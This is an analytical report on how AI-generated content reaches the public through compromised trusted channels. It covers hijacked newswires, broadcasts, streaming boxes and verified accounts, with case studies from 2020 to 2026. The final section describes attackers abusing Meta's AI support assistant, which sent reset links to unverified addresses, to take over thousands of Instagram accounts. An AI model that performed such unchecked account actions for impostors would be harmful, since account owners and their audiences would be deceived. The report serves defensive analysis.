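# When Trusted Channels Are Compromised in AI-Enabled Influence Operations

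## What a trusted channel is and how it can fail

A trusted channel is an outlet, account, broadcast or official whose messages people accept largely because of who sends them. Examples include a national news agency, a ministry's verified social media account and a president speaking on state television. An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people believe or do by deceptive means, and its organisers have good reason to want the credibility of such a channel. Many of them now use synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video made or materially altered with AI. This content usually goes out through anonymous accounts and invented news sites, but it sometimes goes out through a real trusted channel because an attacker has seized the channel, someone has fooled the people who run it, or those people have chosen to deceive their audience.

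People turn to trusted channels to check claims they doubt. In the survey behind the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, respondents most often said they would check a suspicious story with a news source they trust, an official source such as a government website, or a search engine. About 43% would rely on news publishers, either directly or through a search engine or social platform. The Institute warns that people probably overstate their diligence in surveys and that official sources sometimes spread misinformation themselves. Checking a claim on a ministry's website won't expose it as false if the website carries the same claim.

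### Two questions about any message

The receiver of a message can ask whether it really came from the stated sender and whether it is true. Most verification checks only whether it came from that sender.

Computer security has precise terms and strong tools for establishing where data came from, but barely a settled term for whether it is true. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines "data origin authentication" as corroboration that the source of data is as claimed, and "data integrity" as the absence of any unauthorised or accidental change to the data. Shirey adds that integrity in this sense concerns neither the accuracy of the information nor the trustworthiness of its source. Accuracy has a separate entry, "correctness integrity", which Shirey warns is "neither well-known nor precisely defined" as a term.

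To sign a file digitally, the sender uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature over it. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed this exact file, and nobody without the private key can forge the signature. The check doesn't show whether the right person held the key or whether the file's contents are accurate. Content Credentials, an industry standard that attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a media file, have the same limit. They show that the record is intact and that its signer is on a known trust list, but C2PA (2025), the body behind the standard, disclaims any judgment on whether the record is "true". Everyday checks such as a verified badge, a web address or a newsreader's familiar face are much weaker, and they too are evidence about who is speaking rather than whether the message is accurate.

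Every such check ultimately relies on something it does not itself check, called a trust anchor. The signature check relies on a list of approved certificates, the badge on the platform's own records, and a regional newspaper's confidence in a foreign story on the news agency's wire. The term comes from cryptography. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a trust anchor as an authoritative entity "for which trust is assumed" and adds that the security of the whole validation depends on the anchor's certificate being authentic and intact. A check that relies on a bad anchor keeps returning "yes", with no sign of trouble.

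### Takeover, relay and owner-made falsehood

Suppose an interior ministry's verified account posts that the northern border crossing has closed until further notice, and attaches a short video. The crossing is in fact open. This could have happened in three different ways.

One way a trusted channel can fail is a takeover, in which an attacker gains control of a real channel and publishes through it. For example, an attacker steals a press officer's password and posts a video that uses a cloned voice and face to show the minister announcing a closure. A follower who checks the account finds the right name and a genuine badge. The post came from the ministry's account, but the follower wrongly concludes that it came from the ministry. The follower also believes the false announcement, because its supposed author was the only reason to believe it.

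The ministry may instead have posted the video itself, in good faith. For example, a duty officer might receive a fabricated video message in which the neighbouring country's border chief says that the other side has shut its gates. The officer believes it, and the ministry passes the news on. This is a relay, in which a channel's rightful controller passes on synthetic content that someone else made, usually believing it. Followers can correctly confirm that the post came from the ministry and still be misled about whether it is true. The ministry's check on its own source failed, and its followers have no way to see that.

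The ministry may also lie. To keep people away from a protest in the border town, its staff might generate footage of soldiers and lowered barriers and post it as real. This is an owner-made falsehood, in which the rightful controller of a channel knowingly publishes its own synthetic content as real. As with a relay, the origin is genuine and the content is false, but here nobody in charge of the channel wants to correct the record. Orban (2026), in *Civilizational Metamaterials*, a theoretical paper on how institutions keep errors from spreading, describes a case in which an institution's signature is valid but its judgment is compromised. Orban argues that a corrupt institution with perfect signatures is more dangerous than a sound one with poor signatures, because the valid cryptography gives false assurance. The paper has no data to support that ranking, but it fits the ministry example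 reasonably well, since the badge makes the lie persuasive.

An openly signed government post can be an influence operation under the broad definition that Yadav, Riedl and colleagues (2023) use in *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. Their definition also covers billboards and polio vaccination drives. They judge each operation by how openly it shows its origins, how good its content is, and what it asks people to do, and it must pass all three tests to be acceptable in a democracy. False content from an undisguised source therefore fails, as does true content from a disguised one.

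A relay differs from an owner-made falsehood in what the controller knew, which outsiders often can't establish. President George W. Bush and three senior officials made claims on at least 532 occasions that Iraq had or was acquiring weapons of mass destruction and had ties to al-Qaeda. Yadav and colleagues decline to call these claims disinformation because it remains unclear whether the officials knew they were untrue. Yet their summary of the case cites studies and internal reports that found much of the material knowingly false. Investigators would face the same problem with a synthetic video. Relays aren't always innocent, either. In occupied Iraq, the US military secretly paid newspapers to print stories that American troops had written.

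### Impersonation, and asking by another route

In impersonation, someone makes a fake copy of a trusted channel while the real one stays intact. This is much easier to check than the other cases. For example, a stranger opens an account whose name differs from the ministry's by one letter, copies the logo and posts the closure. Many readers won't look closely, but one who compares the account name with the name on the ministry's website will see that the account is fake. Many of the incidents that the European Union's diplomatic service recorded in 2025 were impersonations, with networks such as the Russia-linked Storm-1516 posing as Western news outlets (EEAS, 2026). The same reader would find nothing wrong with the account in a takeover, a relay or an owner-made falsehood.

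A reader with doubts could also phone the ministry. This is out-of-band confirmation, which means checking a message by a route that does not depend on the channel that carried it. NIST's entry for *out of band* simply refers to information sent "through a separate communications channel". How much the call helps depends on what went wrong.

| What happened | Account name and badge | Who composed the post | What the press office answers |
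|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Genuine | An attacker | Denies it |
| Relay | Genuine | The ministry, repeating a fabrication | Confirms it, until someone rechecks the source |
| Owner-made falsehood | Genuine | The ministry | Confirms it |
| Impersonation | Wrong name | A stranger | Denies it |

If the press office would confirm the falsehood, the caller needs to check with someone outside the ministry, such as a lorry driver at the crossing or the border service on the other side.

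According to a NIST security control reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, out-of-band routes, such as a physically separate network or the postal service, do not have the weaknesses of the everyday route, so a compromise of the everyday route should not affect them. Whether that holds depends on how the routes are built. A shared cause is one event or dependency that makes several apparently separate sources fail together. For example, ten newspapers that print the same wire story amount to one source. Similarly, if a ministry's website, text alerts and social media account all use one publishing system, an attacker who enters that system can publish a false post and two confirmations of it.

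The chance that a lie gets past two checks is the chance that it gets past the first, multiplied by the chance that it gets past the second given that the first has failed. If each check misses one lie in ten and they fail independently, one lie in a hundred gets past both. If a shared cause makes them miss the same lies, one in ten gets past both, and the second check adds nothing. Orban similarly argues that provenance systems and verification are not independent, because an actor able to defeat one is more likely to be able to defeat the other. That verbal argument is sound, but the paper's formula wrongly lowers the joint failure rate as the correlation rises.

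### What AI adds, and what it leaves alone

All of these failures can happen without AI. During the occupation of Iraq, the British public relations firm Bell Pottinger, working for the US government, made television segments that looked like the work of Arabic-language news networks. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that such work has become cheaper and better tailored to its target. Faking a convincing voice, face or video used to require specialists, but can now be done with prompts and off-the-shelf services. Generative tools can also copy an institution's house style and internal routines, removing oddities that might have raised suspicion. Many procedures still assume that a familiar voice proves identity and that paperwork that looks right is probably genuine.

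Ferrara's clearest case is a fraud that Hong Kong police described in early 2024. An employee authorised large transfers after joining what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues, which the fraudsters had assembled from publicly available video and voice recordings. The aim was money, so this was not an influence operation, but it worked as a relay because a person with real authority used a real system to act on a fabrication. Ferrara recommends moving from accepting what looks authentic ("artifact-based trust") to accepting what arrives through authenticated and auditable procedures ("process-based trust"). That should help against relays and impersonation. It helps less against an attacker who is already inside the procedure, and not at all against an owner who lies while following the procedure exactly.

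An attacker with a flawless clone of a minister still needs access to the ministry's account. AI can help with the break-in too, and Ferrara describes conversational agents that build rapport with a victim and talk them through a fraud step by step. Once the attacker has access, the quality of the fabrication may matter less. The false mobilisation report that hackers put on the Polish Press Agency's wire in 2024 was "unprofessional-looking", according to the Associated Press' *Poland says a fake news report on mobilizing 200,000 men*. Cheap and convincing fabrication probably makes the most difference in a relay, which needs no break-in because the deceived controller publishes the content.

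Voice cloning has become a standard technique in the operations that the EEAS follows, but the EEAS judged much of the AI material from 2025 to be low-quality. Average viewers could easily recognise some of the videos as inauthentic, and few people engaged with them. Those videos came from networks with little reputation. The same clip might do far better on a ministry's account, but the EEAS figures can't show whether it would.

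### The limits of the record

The EEAS analysed 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025, of which 147 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 the year before. The AI figure includes machine translation and automated accounts as well as cloned voices, so it is not a count of deepfakes. The EEAS says that its sample is neither exhaustive nor representative, and that it does not monitor every region or language. About 88% of the recorded instances were on X, partly because X's data is easier to get than that of most rivals. Because the count covers foreign interference, it mostly excludes governments that deceive their own citizens.

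Some failures of trusted channels are more likely to be discovered than others. The victim of a takeover usually wants to disown the post quickly and in public, while an outlet that has relayed a fabrication has some reason to correct it quietly. A falsehood made by the channel's owner may come out only if an insider talks or an outsider disproves it. The mix of failures among known cases is therefore weak evidence of the mix among all cases. Ferrara treats publicly documented cases as "illustrative lower bounds", since organisations handle many incidents in private.

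Attribution often rests on a government's claim. The EEAS attributed 29% of its incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, though it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks in those as well. After the Polish hack, a deputy prime minister said that everything indicated a Russian attack, while prosecutors, as the agency PAP itself reported, opened a case against "an undetermined person or persons" working with or for foreign intelligence. An owner's claim that its account was hacked may also be false, because an owner could say the same after publishing something it came to regret.

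Analysts sometimes have to infer that AI was used at all. They seldom have the original file or the tool that made it, so they rely on how a clip looks and sounds or on a detection program's score. Detectors do worse after a platform has compressed and re-encoded a video, and Ferrara would treat their output as probabilistic evidence. Odd lip movements can come from a voice clone, ordinary dubbing, or a bad connection.

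## Attackers publishing through real news outlets and broadcasts

A news story passes through several systems before it reaches an audience. Journalists file it in a publishing system, which feeds the outlet's website and, at a news agency, the wire that subscribing newsrooms receive. A television station combines pictures, sound and on-screen text into one feed, which transmitters, cable networks or streaming companies carry to viewers' set-top boxes. An attacker who controls any one of these systems can publish under the outlet's name. Which system the attacker controls determines who sees the false item and whether the outlet can still reach the same people with a correction.

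### The publishing system: the Polish Press Agency

At 14:00 on Friday 31 May 2024, Poland's state-owned newswire, the Polish Press Agency (PAP), carried an "urgent" dispatch stating that Prime Minister Donald Tusk had announced a partial mobilisation starting on 1 July. The dispatch stated that the army would call up 200,000 former soldiers and ordinary civilians, and that "All those mobilised will be sent to Ukraine" (translated by Notes from Poland, 2024). It also listed occupations whose members would have to serve, according to TVP Info (2024), the news site of Polish public television. Experts told the site that the story matched a long-running theme of Russian propaganda, that Western governments are dragging their countries into the war. Poland voted in the European Parliament election nine days after the dispatch appeared.

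The attackers seem to have got in through one PAP employee. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digitisation minister, told PAP (2024) that they had planned the operation for some time and had used password-stealing malware against the employee's accounts. The Record's *Poland to probe Russia-linked cyberattack on state news agency* (2024) reported that the malware had infected the employee's device. With a working login, the attackers published through PAP's own system and didn't need to imitate its wire.

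The attackers took over a trusted channel, but there is no sign that they used AI to write the dispatch. Gawkowski, PAP and the prosecutors described malware, stolen passwords and false information in their statements, but did not mention generated text. The dispatch opens with three blunt sentences that anyone fluent in Polish could have typed in a minute.

Accounts of PAP's reaction time vary in precision but are compatible. The agency's two chiefs wrote in a joint statement, which PAP (2024) published the same afternoon, that it had annulled the reports "immediately". Gawkowski spoke of "reacting within minutes" in an interview quoted in Polskie Radio's *Cyberattack on Poland's national Press Agency PAP* (2024). The Associated Press timed the first withdrawal at eight minutes, which puts it at about 14:08. Tusk's chief of staff denied the story on X about seven minutes later. At 14:20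 the dispatch went out again, and PAP cancelled it a second time.

The dispatch could go out again because cancelling the 14:00 item did not disable the stolen login. PAP then had about twelve minutes to work out which account had sent the item, disable that account and end any session still open on it. On many systems, changing a password doesn't log out someone who is already inside. The malware may also have captured more than one set of credentials. PAP's chiefs said that staff had identified and blocked the path the attackers used, but their statement didn't explain why the 14:20 release got through. CSIRT GOV, the Polish government's computer emergency team, later placed the incident in the chapter on advanced hacking groups in its annual report, *Raport o stanie bezpieczeństwa cyberprzestrzeni RP*.

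Exactly what PAP's subscribers received is less clear, because reports differ on where the dispatch appeared. Notes from Poland and The Record put it on PAP's website. Bloomberg Law's *Poland Suspects Russia Behind False PAP Story on Mobilization* (2024) puts it on the newswire, and Polskie Radio mentions both the website and the service. The Associated Press also describes the hackers pushing the story "to the wire" again after the agency had "killed" it. Subscribing newsrooms most likely saw the urgent item, a cancellation, the same item again and a second cancellation. Tomasz Skory, a journalist whose post Notes from Poland reproduces, described that sequence on X as it happened.

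Cancelling a story doesn't remove copies that newsrooms have already posted, so the last safeguard was the subscribers' own judgment. PAP's chiefs thanked subscribers for helping to stop the disinformation quickly, which suggests that many editors held the story back, though the chiefs gave no figure. The claim still reached social media. BECID, a Baltic centre that fact-checks disinformation, examined a post whose writer treated the mobilisation as real and suggested that a commander named Herem was resigning to avoid sending "our men" to Ukraine.

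### Websites: the Ghostwriter method

Attackers were planting stories on real Polish websites well before generative AI was much use to them. On 22 April 2020, a forged letter appeared on the site of the War Studies Academy, a military university, under the name of its rector, Brigadier General Ryszard Parafianowicz. It urged soldiers to rebel against American "occupation forces". The Polish government's *Atak dezinformacyjny na Polskę* (2020) reports that the hackers replaced one of the site's existing articles with the letter. The academy hosted its site outside the defence ministry's network, so the hackers didn't have to breach a military system to publish it.

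Bush, Gielewska and Kurzynski, writing for the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that articles about the letter, all with the same headline, then appeared on at least three Polish news and opinion sites: prawy.pl, lewy.pl and ono24.info. The hackers had edited old articles and left the original publication dates in place. This gave them working links on real sites without adding a new article that might have alerted the administrators. The sites' own social media accounts never mentioned the stories.

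Accounts tied to Niezależny Dziennik Polityczny were the first to share the articles on Facebook, starting at 13:58. The Polish-language "news" site has apparently invented staff and a record of pro-Russian forgeries. Bush and colleagues counted at least 57 posts by these accounts in Facebook groups. Ordinary users then joined in. The articles drew more than 3,000 interactions, and the comments the researchers reviewed were approving rather than sceptical. The operation ended only when the academy and the site owners noticed the forgeries and removed them.

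In July 2020 the security company FireEye named Ghostwriter, a campaign that planted false stories on real news sites in Poland, Lithuania and Latvia. The method requires a poorly defended website, someone who can write the language, and accounts to spread the link. It was still in use in February 2024, when, according to The Record, suspected Russian hackers posted fake war news on several popular Ukrainian outlets.

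The forged articles stayed up much longer than the PAP dispatch, probably because few people were in a position to notice them. Every subscriber to a national newswire sees an urgent item at once, but an altered two-month-old article is seen only by people who follow a link to it, and in this case the attackers supplied the links.

### Website and ticker together: Ukraine 24

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers breached two Ukrainian news outlets. They put a deepfake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on the website of Segodnya, a Russian-language tabloid, as Thalen reported in *Hackers drop deepfake of Zelenskyy ordering troops to surrender*. The television channel Ukraine 24 carried text in its news ticker. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) likewise describes the broadcast as carrying a written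 summary of the video. People often remember the deepfake as airing on television, and some press accounts say it did, but the more detailed ones don't support that.

In the video, a figure resembling Zelensky stood at a podium, announced that he was giving up Donbas and told everyone to lay down their arms. According to a summary in the *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, the ticker text had a similar message: Zelensky had "wanted to take Donbas", had failed and had fled Kyiv. DFRLab also examined the copy of the video that a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel had posted. The file's metadata gave a creation time on 16 March, two hours before the upload. That fits a video made or exported for use the same day, but metadata is easy to alter and re-encoding a file can reset it.

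How the hackers got in is unclear. Ukraine 24 announced both breaches in a single Facebook post that blamed "enemy hackers". The breaches may have coincided because the two outlets shared a system, or because one team prepared two separate break-ins in advance.

The correction was fast, partly because the attackers controlled only the ticker, while the presenters kept the picture and the sound. A clip embedded in LADbible's *Zelenskyy Posts Video To Rubbish Fake Surrender Message* shows the presenters realising on air that the false message is scrolling below them. The Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian media monitor, quotes the channel's Facebook post, which reads in part "This is a fake! Fake!" In the post, the channel also reminded viewers that it had warned them about such a thing. Zelensky then recorded a video in which he said that the only people he would invite to surrender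 were Russian soldiers. *"Zelenskyy surrender" statement appears on live TV, President reacts* (Petrenko, 2022), a news report time-stamped 12:59, already describes his reply. It is not clear how long the ticker text ran.

The video stayed online longer elsewhere. JOE quotes Meta's head of security policy as saying that the company had removed it and alerted other platforms. By then it had hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook, according to *States and disinformation* (Taran, 2026). Users of the Russian network VKontakte spread the ticker text and the video, and DFRLab found Russian commenters who thought Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind.

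Many viewers could see that the fake was bad. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that it "wasn't convincing, and he [Zelensky] could reply fast". Those are two separate reasons for its failure, so the episode doesn't show how a good fake would have done against the same quick reply, or how this one would have done if Zelensky had been out of contact for a day. Poor lip movements gave viewers a reason to doubt the video, but a line of text in a real channel's ticker looks the same whether it is true or false.

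### The broadcast feed: a fake Putin

On 5 June 2023, listeners in Russian regions bordering Ukraine heard what sounded like an emergency address by President Vladimir Putin. According to DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023), the voice said that Ukrainian troops "armed to the teeth by NATO" had invaded the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions. It declared martial law there, told residents to evacuate deeper into Russia, and announced a general mobilisation. Fighters opposed to Putin were already operating near Belgorod, so an invasion was plausible.

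The main outlet affected was Mir, a public broadcaster headquartered in Moscow. Doak (2023), a fact-checker, reports that the fake Putin address aired on both its television and radio channels. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said there had been a hack "on Mir radio and in some networks", as quoted by Semafor. It is uncertain how the attackers gained access. Voronezh authorities described a "hacking of radio broadcasting frequencies", according to Geo News' *Russian radio stations play Putin's fake message after hacking*, which would suggest that someone overrode the signal on its way to listeners. Peskov's remark about networks would also fit an intrusion into the systems that distribute Mir's programmes to local stations. The International Press Institute's *Fake Putin speech broadcasted by radio in regions near Ukraine* (2023) lists the source of the attack as unknown.

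The regional authorities disagreed about where it happened. Belgorod and Voronezh warned their residents about the fake. Rostov's information ministry told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that reports of a hacked regional station were untrue: "There was no hack." Many outlets nevertheless list Rostov among the affected regions. Much of that coverage goes back to the independent Russian outlet Meduza, which relied on anonymous Telegram channels, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian radio stations broadcast panicky announcement by Putin* (2023). The denial concerned a local station and a post about one FM frequency, so it could be accurate even if Mir's programmes did carry the address in Rostov. The officials may also have wanted to calm people.

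The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023) describes the voice as "likely" artificially generated, and Belgorod's regional administration called the message a "deep fake". Both descriptions seem to rest on how the voice sounded. A skilled impressionist or an edit of old speeches could have produced something similar, but a cloned voice is the simplest explanation. Radio also suits a voice clone well because there are no lip movements to match. It isn't certain what television viewers saw, because Semafor describes a deepfake video while The Moscow Times describes a voice on the radio.

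Mir said the hijack lasted around 40 minutes, the longest confirmed time on air among the three fake announcements in a national leader's name. The layer the attackers compromised is probably part of the reason. PAP could cancel the false dispatch through the same wire that had carried it, and Ukraine 24's presenters could still speak on air, but a station that has lost its whole output can't broadcast a correction until engineers regain control. Listeners had to learn the truth from Peskov, the regional authorities or each other.

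Nobody established who broadcast the fake Putin address. Euromaidan Press' *Hackers air Putin deepfakes on Russian TV, radio ahead of Ukraine's counteroffensive* described it as apparent support for Ukraine's coming offensive and connected it with other broadcast intrusions in occupied Crimea. Earlier intrusions into Russian television had mostly carried open protest. In May 2023, for example, hackers replaced coverage of Moscow's Victory Day parade with an anti-war message that no viewer would have mistaken for the station's own. The Putin address used the same kind of access more deceptively, since it depended on listeners believing that the station was operating normally.

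### The set-top box: an AI newsreader

At about 10.30 pm on 10 December 2023, a Dubai resident was watching BBC News when the picture froze and a message appeared that read, "We have no choice but to hack to deliver this message to you." An AI-generated newsreader then presented a bulletin about Palestinian women and children in Israeli prisons, with graphic pictures and a running count of the dead and wounded. Khaleej Times' *Cyberattack disrupts TV services, rattles some residents with graphic content from Gaza* (2023) collected this account and others from local viewers. One woman, whose children were in the room, said every channel she switched to showed the same thing.

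The affected viewers were using a popular streaming box, the HK1RBOXX, which draws on unlicensed copies of television channels. Adweek notes that the hackers had not breached the BBC. The company behind the streaming service told subscribers that someone had hacked its systems. Obaidullah Kazmi, founder of the Dubai security firm Credo, thought the attackers had compromised the servers that feed the boxes rather than the boxes themselves. A breach there would explain why all the channels failed together, and would also mean that BBC engineers watching their own output would have seen nothing wrong.

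Changing channels was a sensible check, but every channel came through the same box, so one breach had replaced them all. Because the attackers had announced themselves, seeing the same thing on every channel revealed the hack. If they had instead run a plausible news bulletin with each channel's own logo, changing channels would have seemed to confirm the story.

At first nobody knew who was responsible. In February 2024, Microsoft's *Iran accelerates cyber ops against Israel from chaotic start* (2024) described the operation as the first Iranian influence operation the company had found in which AI was a key component of the message. In a fuller account, *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas*, Microsoft attributes the operation to Cotton Sandstorm, a group it links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, working behind an invented activist group called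 "For Humanity". Under that name, the hackers posted videos on Telegram of themselves breaking into three streaming services. Outlets and viewers in the UAE, Canada and the UK reported matching disruptions. Iran's Foreign Ministry didn't immediately answer a request for comment from the broadcaster VOA, and the published reports give Microsoft's conclusion without the technical evidence behind it.

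The AI newsreader played a small part in the deception. It didn't imitate a real presenter, and an on-screen message had already told viewers that this was a hack. The hackers appeared to be concerned activists, but Microsoft believes a state was responsible. AI let them produce a presentable bulletin without a studio or a presenter willing to show their face. Viewers could see at once that something was wrong, but the problem was still unresolved on Monday morning, about ten hours later. It isn't clear whether the bulletin was still playing by then or the channels were simply down. The service's customers were also badly placed to complain because their boxes were illegal, and Khaleej Times identified the customers only by initials.

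### Intrusions in 2026

On 2 March 2026, during American and Israeli strikes on Iran, the Russian state outlet RT posted a 36-second clip on X that appeared to show a hijacked Iranian sports channel, reportedly IRIB TV3. *Iran TV 'hacked' by Trump, Netanyahu* (Hotilin, 2026) describes President Donald Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, on a split screen. Persian subtitles call on Iranians to rise against the government. According to the post, a blackout followed.

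Nothing in that account indicates that the footage was synthetic. It describes Trump speaking at a podium and Netanyahu speaking in an office, and such clips would be easy to take from real recordings. The subtitles are more suspect, because few Iranian viewers could check them against English or Hebrew speech in half a minute, and a false translation doesn't require AI. The evidence for the hijack is also thin. RT itself called the clip unverified, it came from a pro-Israel activist and a political commentator, and Iranian officials hadn't confirmed the extent of any hack. Someone could also have fabricated a short clip of a television screen, so the safest description is a reported takeover with apparently genuine footage.

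Two security failures in October 2026 gave attackers more ways into news outlets. *How to Protect Your Station From PHP2Shell* (Langan, 2026) advised radio and television stations on a critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Administrators were taking affected sites offline to protect them. A flaw in such a widely used language could expose many outlets' websites at once.

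In the same week, attackers compromised an intermediate certificate belonging to the company eMudhra. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a site really belongs to the address shown. Langan warns that attackers could use the compromised certificate to forge others, and that rarely updated devices are most at risk. With a forged certificate, an attacker who can redirect a reader's connection could show a fake page at a newspaper's correct address. Readers would then be unable to spot the fake by checking the web address, as they are usually advised to do.

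### How the hijacks came to light

The hijacks that were exposed quickly all made enormous claims, announcing a surrender, a declaration of martial law or a mobilisation. Journalists rush to check news that big, and the leader it misquotes will deny it within minutes. Attackers may choose such claims because they expect to lose access soon and want the largest effect before then. A smaller lie might work better, such as a changed casualty figure in a genuine report or one false sentence in an old article. The forged articles of 2020 came closest to this and spread for hours among readers who approved of them. Hijacks that use smaller lies are also the least likely to appear in any list of known cases, so the short durations below probably overstate how quickly defenders expose hijacks.

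| Case | Layer that attackers controlled | Content | Duration | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Studies Academy and three Polish sites, April 2020 | Websites | Forged letter and rewritten old articles; no sign of AI | Hours | The academy and site owners found the forgeries |
| Ukraine 24 and Segodnya, March 2022 | Ticker in the broadcast feed; website | Surrender text on the ticker; deepfake video on the website | Unclear; Zelensky had replied by 12:59 | Presenters saw the ticker; Zelensky's own video; poor quality of the fake |
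| Mir and other Russian stations, June 2023 | Broadcast feed, by an unknown route | Putin's voice, probably AI-generated, declaring martial law | About 40 minutes | Denials from the Kremlin and regional authorities |
| Streaming boxes in the UAE and elsewhere, December 2023 | Streaming company's servers, probably | AI newsreader with pictures of Palestinian victims | Unresolved after about ten hours | The hackers' own on-screen message |
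| Polish Press Agency, May 2024 | Publishing system, through a stolen login | Text announcing mobilisation; no sign of AI | About eight minutes, then a shorter or similar spell from 14:20 | PAP disowned it; government denial; doubts among journalists |
| IRIB TV3, March 2026 (unverified) | Broadcast feed, reportedly | Trump and Netanyahu speeches, apparently genuine, with Persian subtitles | At least 36 seconds, if the clip is real | The content was plainly hostile to the channel's owner |

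## Takeover of verified and official accounts

An attacker can seize an official's social media account without breaking into a government computer, because the account sits on a platform that someone else runs. The platform stores the password, decides who may reset it and displays the verified badge, and a phone company or email provider is often involved in the login too. A newspaper's staff can delete a false story because they run the system that published it, but an official who has lost access to an account may need the platform's help to remove a false post.

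### What a verified badge attests

A verified badge is a mark that a platform puts beside an account's name after checking something about its holder. These checks have changed over time. Until late 2022, Twitter (now X) gave its blue badge to prominent people and organisations after its staff had confirmed who ran the account. It then began selling the blue badge to subscribers and gave governments a grey one. Even a careful check only establishes who held the account at the time.

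Logging in to an account is separate from verifying it. Anyone who supplies the password, and sometimes a second proof of identity, gets the account along with its name, followers and badge. Suppose the interior ministry's account was verified in 2021, when an official sent the platform a letter on headed paper. Two of the press officers who knew the password have since left, and one still has it saved on a laptop at home. Followers see the same badge whether the ministry's staff, the former press officer or someone who stole the laptop is posting.

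Government badges still help against impersonation, since a stranger who opens a lookalike account can't easily get one. That probably makes real official accounts more attractive to steal, because the thief gets a badge they couldn't have obtained by applying honestly.

### Why account recovery is the weak point

People forget passwords, lose phones and change jobs, so every platform needs a way for rightful owners to get back into their accounts. This process, called account recovery, is hard to secure because everyone who uses it, honest or not, lacks the usual proof of who they are. The platform has to accept other evidence, such as access to an email address on file, control of a phone number, a familiar device, a video selfie or a convincing conversation with support staff.

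An attacker can take over an account by getting past either its login or its recovery process, so having both doesn't add protection the way a second check on a message does. Suppose a determined attacker would get past the login one time in a thousand and recovery one time in ten. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.999 × 0.9), or about 10.1%. Making the login ten times harder to get past lowers that only to 10.0%.

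Platforms can't simply make account recovery very strict, because that locks out real owners, as happened at Meta. *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (Meta, 2025) admitted that the company's support hadn't always met expectations and described a simpler recovery process. It relied more on recognising a user's familiar devices and locations, with a video selfie as an optional extra proof. Meta reported that the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada, but didn't give the rates themselves. A relative rise of 30% could mean going from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 78%. Meta also didn't publish how many impostors the new process admitted, so outsiders couldn't tell whether recovery had improved or had only become easier to pass.

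Official accounts are probably harder to recover safely than personal ones. A team usually runs them, and the phone number or email address on file may belong to someone who left years ago. When a support agent is told that a ministry's press officer has lost access and that the contact details are out of date, the claim is often true, so an impostor can plausibly make it too.

### Meta's support assistant

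Meta began testing an AI support assistant in late 2025 and released it widely in March 2026. The assistant could act on requests, whereas ordinary help pages only give instructions. Meta (2026) listed resetting passwords among its tasks and promised replies "typically in under five seconds". The company had also started offering it to people who couldn't log in, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta's product page, *Customer support*, advertised help with regaining access to an account.

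Intruders used an AI-assisted recovery tool of this kind against Instagram users. According to Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April, the company discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people. The flaw was therefore open to abuse for at least 44 days. Hackers may have known about it for longer, because Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports the news site 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had discussed it since March.

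Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a tool that locked-out users could ask to email them a password-reset link. The system should have checked that the address the person gave matched the one on the account, but it didn't, and it sent links to addresses that had no connection with the account. Recovery by email relies on the real owner being the person most likely to control the address on file, so receiving a link at an address the requester chose is not evidence of ownership. According to Engadget, the tool also seems to have used the requester's apparent location as evidence, which an outsider can fake.

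*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) draws on internal Meta documents that counted about 34,000 affected accounts, of which intruders breached 20,000. The other 14,000 probably include many accounts where someone triggered a reset but couldn't log in. The 20,000 figure may be too high. SecurityWeek notes that it covers accounts that were reset through the tool, lacked two-factor authentication and had probably been entered by an intruder, and that some of those resets may have come from the real owners. Intruders took over more than 3,500 accounts and changed their usernames.

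A few of the stolen accounts belonged to people or institutions that many would regard as trusted. Isaac and Tan report that in late May 2026 the Instagram account of Barack Obama's White House, silent since 2017, began posting messages that derided President Donald Trump. Engadget describes one post as an AI-generated image with a message that translates as "the White House is under Shiites' control". Intruders also took the account of Chief Master Sergeant John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force, while the United States was at war with Iran. *Hackers breach senior US Space Force official's Instagram account* (Lyngaas and Cohen) describes a video on it that used the voice of "Hanoi Hannah", a propagandist of the Vietnam War, urging American soldiers to "leave a sinking ship". The video could have been made without AI, by editing an old recording.

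Neither set of posts looked like the account owner's work. *Pro-Iran Hackers Outsmart Meta AI Chatbot, Access High-Profile Accounts* (FDD, 2026) warns that intruders could use the same access to post subtler messages. For example, a notice from Bentivegna's account asking Space Force personnel to fill in a form would have looked routine. He seems to have worried about something similar, because he told colleagues not to click on any links the account posted.

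Bentivegna gave that warning on Facebook on Sunday night, 31 May, while he was still trying to regain his Instagram account. Facebook was a sensible choice only because the intruders hadn't reached it. Meta owns both services, and its letter to Nebraska listed connected accounts among the things that intruders could have accessed.

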